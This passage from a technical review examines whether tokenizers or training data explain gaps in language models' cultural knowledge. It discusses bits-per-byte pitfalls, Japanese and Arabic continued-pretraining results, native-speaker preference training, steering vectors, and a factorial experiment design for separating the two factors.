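Many researchers describe BPB as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that it is not. Their main evidence comes from models that have not learned anything. An untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of size *V* about the same probability, so each token costs log₂ *V* bits and

BPB = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ *V*.

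Suppose two tokenizers each have 131,072 entries, and an untrained model gives every token equal probability, so each token takes 17 bits. If one tokenizer cuts a 12-byte text into three tokens and the other cuts it into six, their untrained models have a BPB of 4.25 and 8.5. The first model seems twice as good, although neither has learned anything about language. This happens because BPE has already merged common strings into single tokens, which makes those strings more likely even when all tokens have equal probability.

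Vocabulary size also affects bits per byte, and the best size differs by language. For untrained models, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest bits per byte with about 24,000 entries on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. On Chinese, bits per byte was still falling at more than a million entries.

They also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: with a fixed tokenizer, only the true probabilities of the text get the best score; two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they split the text; and untrained models tie. BPB has the first two but not the third. It correctly measures how many bits a tokenizer and a model together need to encode a text, but not how much of the result is due to what the model has learned.

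This affects Meister and colleagues' conclusions to different degrees. Their vocabularies are almost the same size, so an untrained model needs about the same number of bits per token with each tokenizer, but the number of tokens varies. If a tokenizer has left a language out, it uses more tokens for that language, and the model starts with a higher BPB. The harm they measured after training could include some of that disadvantage. Token counts may also vary most for languages with little data, which could contribute to the correlation of −0.52.

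The Tamil result is more reliable because the difference in BPB before training can't explain it. The tokenizer with extra Tamil entries uses 62% fewer tokens per word, so an untrained model's BPB in Tamil would be 62% lower with it than with the ordinary tokenizer. After training, BPB was higher with the extra entries.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also dispute that lower BPB means a better model. For the *TokEval* models, which have 85 different tokenizers, they compared BPB on four tests with the scores on those tests. If lower BPB went with better scores, the correlations would be strongly negative. They were +0.02 for English grammar, −0.30 for mathematics, and −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests.

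One reason is that BPB includes costs that don't affect which answer a model chooses. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Turkey is" and gives Ankara a probability of 0.04, Istanbul 0.03, Izmir 0.02 and Bursa 0.01. The four options together have a probability of 0.10. The cost of the right answer, 4.64 bits, then has two parts:

−log₂ 0.04 = −log₂ 0.10 − log₂ (0.04 / 0.10) = 3.32 + 1.32.

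The first part measures how unlikely the model is to give any of the four options, and the second measures how unlikely it is to choose the right one among them. If another tokenizer doubled all four probabilities, the total would fall by one bit and BPB would improve, but the model would still choose Ankara by the same margin. Across 49 models from *TokSuite* and *TokEval*, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part.

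The task scores in the study of 54 tokenizers are also mixed. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, in 24 languages, the tokenizer properties associated with lower BPB were also associated with higher accuracy. On the *TokSuite* questions, average accuracy was unrelated to average BPB (a correlation of −0.05). Meister and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to how well models predict text.

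The objection is most serious for their advice on choosing a tokenizer. They predict which of two tokenizers will lead to the lower average BPB, without training a model, by measuring nine properties of each tokenizer in each language. The prediction was right for 89% of pairs, compared with 73.5% when they used a single overall value for each property. This could save developers a lot of computation, but a tokenizer chosen this way may not lead to a model that answers questions better.

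### Names and dishes remain untested

Neither team measured how models treat cultures. FLORES+ contains the same sentences in every language, and the *TokSuite* questions are mostly about general facts. BPB is also too coarse to detect a change in a single name. If a new tokenizer made a dish's name eight times less probable, it would add only 3 bits. In a 1,000-byte passage that mentions the dish once, BPB would rise by 0.003, about as much as it changes between random restarts.

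Researchers could use the models to run a version of the experiment proposed earlier for Arabic names. Arabic is one of the 31 languages, and some of the 54 tokenizers will keep a name such as *djedida* whole while others split it. The tokenizers also differ in thousands of other entries, so the researchers would have to compare many names within each model. Models of this size may be too weak to extract names from text reliably, so the test would have to use the probabilities they assign.

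## Changing the training data while keeping the tokenizer

The comparison of 54 tokenizers used the same text collection throughout. The reverse experiment keeps the tokenizer and changes the text. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), a large early study of training data, Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models covering about 250 languages, varying how much text each language had and how much text in other languages they mixed in. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped languages with little text of their own, at best by about as much as adding a third more text in the same language. Languages with plenty of text did worse in mixed models. But the models had at most 45 million parameters, and the study measured how well they predicted text, not what they knew about a culture.

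Experiments that pretrain models from scratch on text from different regions and then test local knowledge are still rare. *MAPLE* (2026) comes close. It trained ten 500-million-parameter models on news articles, with one pair for each of four continents and one pair for all four combined. Both models in a pair used the same tokenizer and articles, but only one model's articles began with labels giving their web address, country and continent. Any difference within a pair therefore comes from the labels. Comparing the African model with the American one would test the effect of regional text, but the corpus has about 4 million African articles and 10 million American ones, so researchers would first have to cut both sets to the same size.

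Most of the evidence comes from continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further on text from one language or region.

### Further training on Japanese and other regional text

Some of the clearest results are for Japanese. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) wrote and collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and set aside 150 per culture for testing. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 against reference answers, and its scores correlated strongly with those of native speakers (0.93). The researchers tested several models alongside their Swallow versions, which were further pretrained and instruction-tuned in Japanese.

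| Base model | Japanese culture score: base | Japanese culture score: Swallow version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.63 | 5.69 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 5.82 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 5.09 | 6.51 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 5.85 | 6.73 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.34 | 3.41 |
| Mistral, 8 × 7 billion | 3.06 | 4.76 |

Every model improved, and the small Llama model scored almost as high as an ordinary Llama model nearly nine times its size. Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter version improved most on questions about language, proverbs and slang, from 2.33 to 5.10. These gains can be attributed to the training data only for the Swallow models that kept their base model's tokenizer. The Japanese instruction training also contributed an unknown share.

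*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that continued pretraining improves a model's understanding of Japanese culture at about the same cost as training a new model from scratch. A new model can have a tokenizer designed for Japanese, while a continued one starts with a vocabulary that its first developer chose for other purposes. The similar cost suggests that an inherited vocabulary isn't a large disadvantage in Japanese, but this doesn't follow if the developers of the continued models added Japanese entries to the vocabulary.

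Regional text is harder to find for many other cultures. *NileChat* (2025) built a model for Egyptian and Moroccan users by continuing pretraining on 98.57 billion words. It used another model to translate educational texts from English into the two dialects and to write new texts with local expressions and fictional local characters. About 2.3 million articles from Egyptian and Moroccan news sites supplied the local context. Translated lessons teach a model the dialect but little about life in Cairo or Fez, which is presumably why *NileChat* added the local material.

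NileChat builds on a base model chosen partly because its tokenizer encodes Standard Arabic compactly. Although the project is mainly about data, the choice of tokenizer can also affect its results, so a comparison with other Arabic models would include the effects of both.

*MSQA* (2026) compares small models made for French users with general ones. It treats the results only as evidence of a trend, because the models also differ in design and training goals. It recommends text written by local people rather than translated text. In its broader tests, letting a model search the web did not consistently close gaps in cultural knowledge.

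Some cultural knowledge may be hard to find in any text, because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. Native speakers told Guo and colleagues that they could answer 96% of the Chinese questions about social norms, and all of those about everyday common sense, without looking anything up. Yet the best of the top ten Google results scored an average of only 2.69 for social norms and 2.90 for common sense. The large models did far better, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring above 9, so models can learn a fact from scattered examples even when it is hard to look up.

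### Arabic versions of Llama

The AceGPT models are versions of Meta's Llama adapted to Arabic. The original kept the Llama-2 tokenizer, whose Arabic entries are little more than single letters, so an Arabic word takes 5.38 tokens on average. For the next version, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion*, added 12,800 Arabic entries, which reduced the average to 1.71. They call this model AraLLaMA, but its download page, FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT v1.5 13B*, uses the name AceGPT-v1.5.

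Zhu and colleagues added the entries in 16 stages, starting with only a few and roughly doubling the number added at each stage. Each new token started with the average embedding of the pieces it replaced, so the model didn't have to learn it from scratch. Over the same stages, they raised the Arabic share of the training text from 30% to 90%, so the tokenizer and the data changed together.

AceGPT-v2 is based on Llama-3. In *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe training it on 100 billion tokens of mixed text, then adding Arabic text that a smaller model had rewritten to correct errors and remove offensive or contentious material. The model seems to have kept Llama-3's tokenizer. Its settings file, *AceGPT-v2-8B / config.json*, lists a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, the same number as Llama-3. Individual entries could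 still differ, but adding Arabic words would normally have made the vocabulary larger.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on ArabicMMLU, a test of school subjects and regional knowledge from Arab countries.

| Adapted model | Tokenizer | Base model's score | Adapted model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-7B | Llama-2's | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| AceGPT-13B | Llama-2's | 36.1 | 46.1 |
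| AceGPT-v1.5-7B | Llama-2's plus 12,800 Arabic entries | 33.4 | 37.0 |
| AceGPT-v1.5-13B | Llama-2's plus 12,800 Arabic entries | 36.1 | 47.6 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | apparently Llama-3's | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| AceGPT-v2-70B | apparently Llama-3's | 65.5 | 66.6 |

The original AceGPT provides the clearest evidence that changing the training data matters. It kept Llama-2's tokenizer, and further training raised the score by 10 points in the larger model and 2.9 in the smaller one. AceGPT-v1.5 had a much better tokenizer for Arabic and its own training run of 480 billion tokens, yet it scored only 1.5 and 0.7 points higher than the original. The new tokenizer's more obvious benefit was speed. In a test of the 7-billion-parameter chat models, AceGPT-v1.5 generated 20.4 Arabic words per second and Llama-2 generated 4.6.

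Comparing v1.5 with v2 can't show whether enlarging the vocabulary is better than keeping it, because the base models differ. Llama-3-8B scored 45.8% before any extra Arabic training, almost as much as the 13-billion-parameter v1.5 model scored after it. The amount and type of Arabic text also differ, and so does the test procedure. Liang and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, while Zhu and colleagues used none. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require training Llama-2 twice on the same Arabic text, once with the new vocabulary entries and once without.

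Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with TinyLLaMA, a model with about a billion parameters. It scored 36.5% on ArabicMMLU without new vocabulary entries, 38.5% when they added all the entries at once and 40.7% when they added them in stages. The 2.2-point gap between the last two scores comes from the schedule, since both models ended up with an enlarged vocabulary. If the model without new entries also didn't get the extra Arabic pretraining, the 2-point gain from adding entries all at once is partly due to the data.

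Evidence on culture itself is less consistent. On ACVA, a test of Arab culture and values, continued training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's score from 77.5 to 80.2 on a cleaned set of questions. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 83.7 to 82.6 on the same set but rose from 80.3 to 81.4 on the full test. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* reports a gap between Western and Arab places that was about four points smaller for AceGPT-v2 than for Llama-3.3. More Arabic text may have narrowed the gap, but AceGPT-v2 comes from an earlier Llama-3 model, so Llama-3.3's later training could also explain the difference.

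### Preference data from native speakers

A model's behaviour also depends on post-training, which changes neither the tokenizer nor the pretraining data. An and Rudinger found that rebalancing first names at this stage barely changed how BERT treated them. For CARE, Guo and colleagues used human judgments instead. Native speakers rated 31,700 answers that nine models gave to 3,490 questions, mostly about the speakers' own culture.

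The researchers then trained four models on pairs containing the best and worst answers to each question. The method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They used 1,513 training questions for Chinese, 644 for Arabic and 757 for Japanese. Each model answered the test questions in the language of the culture.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
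|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve scores rose, though two rose by less than 0.1. Guo and colleagues conclude that models which already know more about a culture gain more from this training. Mistral fits that conclusion because it started lowest and gained least, but Llama started well behind Gemma and Qwen and gained the most in all three cultures. Models with high scores also have less room to improve.

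Preference training on the Japanese data added only 0.01 points to the ordinary Mistral model but 0.40 to its Swallow version, as one would expect if a model needs some knowledge before it can learn which answers people prefer. For Llama and Gemma, however, the Swallow versions gained less than the ordinary models (0.32 against 0.48 for Llama, and 0.10 against 0.19 for Gemma). For all three, Swallow's Japanese training improved the score by far more than the preference data did.

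Some of the improvement has little to do with culture. Guo and colleagues also trained the models on general preference data, which favors truthful and helpful answers. In Arabic, one such dataset raised Gemma's score to 5.77, nearly as high as the cultural data did, and raised Llama's slightly higher than the cultural data did. In Chinese, general data lowered Gemma's score, while the cultural data raised it. Native judgments clearly mattered for Gemma in Chinese, but in Arabic much of the gain may come from better answers in general.

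*The Masked Advantage* (2026) also separates language skill from cultural knowledge. It tests five models that were each trained further for one language. All five did better in their language than general models did on average. But once the comparison accounts for general language skill, only the Greek and Polish models had a larger advantage in local knowledge than the general models, and the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. The extra training may not explain all of these differences, because each model was compared with an average of other models and not with its own earlier version.

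### Knowledge that a model does not use by default

A model may have learned something about a culture and still not use it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

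They tested seven models with questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, most of which had one American answer and one from a country where people speak the language. One question, for example, asked whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They measured what they call the explicit–implicit localization gap:

gap = *P*(local answer | "I live in [country]" + English question) − *P*(local answer | translated question alone).

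The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, at 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula changes the language as well as the context, so part of the gap could come from weak Bengali or from the way the tokenizer splits it. But the gap shrank greatly when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the translated question. Since the question stayed in the same language, poor language skills or a bad tokenizer can't explain most of the gap.

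Veselovsky and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour from the inside. They recorded its internal representations of prompts with and without a phrase such as "I live in Turkey", and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = average(*h* with the phrase) − average(*h* without it).

While the model wrote its answer, the researchers added a multiple of *v* to its internal representation at one layer. The table shows the percentage of answers from Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) that were local.

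| Questions | No mention of country | With *v* added | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 79.7 | 100.0 |
| First names | 60.7 | 73.7 | 90.9 |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75.2 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| Questions generated by OpenAI's o1 | 55.7 | 60.6 | 78.6 |

When the prompt didn't name a country, the model chose the local city less than half the time, worse than random guessing. A vector calculated only from questions about first names raised the share of local cities to 66.7%. The model therefore seems to represent "answer for this country" in a way that is not tied to a single topic.

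These figures may overstate how much the model has learned, since recognizing that Sergey is the Russian name is much easier than naming a Russian dish unaided. The default answer is also sometimes reasonable, because someone who writes in French may live in Dakar or Montreal, but the test counts only answers for France as local.

But stating the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotypical. Adding the vector instead kept the stories more varied, and another model judged them less stereotypical. Both methods change the output without changing the tokenizer or the training, just as asking for British English made larger models write less American text. Someone who tests a model with only one prompt could therefore mistake a default for missing knowledge.

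### Two tokenizers and two datasets

To separate the tokenizer's effect from the data's, researchers need to train at least four models. Let *G*(*t*, *d*) be the accuracy gap between Western and Arab names for tokenizer *t* and dataset *d*, where 0 is the original version and 1 the new one. The new tokenizer might have more entries for Arab names, and the new dataset more text about Arab places and people. Then

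tokenizer effect = *G*(1, 0) − *G*(0, 0),

data effect = *G*(0, 1) − *G*(0, 0),

interaction = *G*(1, 1) − *G*(1, 0) − *G*(0, 1) + *G*(0, 0).

Suppose the four models have these invented gaps, in percentage points:

| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 15 | 8 |
| New tokenizer | 12 | 3 |

The tokenizer effect is 12 − 15 = −3 and the data effect is 8 − 15 = −7. Changing both reduces the gap to 3, which is 2 points lower than the 5 expected from adding the two effects. The interaction is therefore 3 − 12 − 8 + 15 = −2. One possible reason is that the added text gives the model enough examples of the new tokens.

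How much of the gap the tokenizer causes depends on the training data. The new tokenizer narrows the gap by 3 points with the original data and by 5 with the new data. A developer who can't get more Arabic text should expect the smaller benefit.

The experiment that added Tamil text and Tamil vocabulary entries used this design. Its interaction was also a further reduction, 0.181 − 0.267 + 0.052 = −0.034 bits per byte, but the experiment measured only how well the models predicted Tamil.

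An interaction is also harder to measure than either effect alone, because it combines the random errors of four results. If chance typically shifts each gap by 1 point, it shifts the interaction by √4 = 2 points, which is as large as the interaction in the example. Training each model from four random starts would halve that error to 1 point, but would take 16 training runs. This would be practical with models the size of MAPLE's, although they might be too weak for difficult questions.

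The four models need the same architecture, vocabulary size, training settings and test questions. They also need the same post-training and prompts, since either can change a model's answers about culture. The researchers should build both tokenizers before changing the models' training data and keep them fixed, because retraining them on the new data would change them too. The added Arabic text should replace the same amount of other Arabic text of a similar kind. Otherwise a model might improve because it was trained on more Arabic or better writing, rather than on more information about Arab places.

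The amount of text and the number of tokens can't both be equal, so researchers should report results with each one matched. They should also report accuracy for each culture separately, since a gap can fall from 15 points to 8 because the model got better at Arab names or worse at Western ones.

### Tests without access to training

An auditor who can't retrain a model can still rule out some explanations by comparing names from two cultures that match in token count and in frequency in an open corpus such as Dolma. If the model still does worse on one culture's names, neither factor can explain the difference, though ambiguity or the content of the text might. If the model's training data is secret, the frequencies only estimate how often the names appeared in it.

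Parallel translations help show whether a model lacks a fact or struggles with a particular language. CAMeL-2 and Camellia both include English versions, and Naous and colleagues also translated Camellia's Indian material between Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. If a model can explain an Indian dish in English and Hindi but not in Malayalam, it has learned about the dish, so the failure in Malayalam could come from the spelling, the tokens or a shortage of Malayalam text. If it fails in all five languages and the dish is also rare in open corpora, scarce data is the more likely explanation.

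The auditor can then repeat the failed questions in the same language, this time naming the country. If the answers improve, the model had at least some of the knowledge but wasn't using it by default.

Auditors can also use public models to roughly test the effect of training data when a developer has trained a model further and kept its tokenizer. For example, an auditor could check that Llama-3-8B and its further-trained version, AceGPT-v2-8B, split the names of Arab places and dishes in the same way, then ask both models the same questions about them. Any difference in the answers could come from anything the developers did to AceGPT-v2, including the rewritten text, but not from tokenization.

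If a developer hasn't disclosed the languages in a model's training data, an auditor can estimate the mix from the model's output. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* does this for pretraining data, using models that have only been pretrained because later training can change what a model writes. The order of a tokenizer's merges gives a separate estimate of the language mix in the text used to build the vocabulary. If a language makes up much more of the tokenizer's text than of the model's, the auditor has reason to look for under-trained tokens in that language. Neither estimate shows how the model would behave with a different tokenizer, which can only be tested by training a model with that tokenizer.
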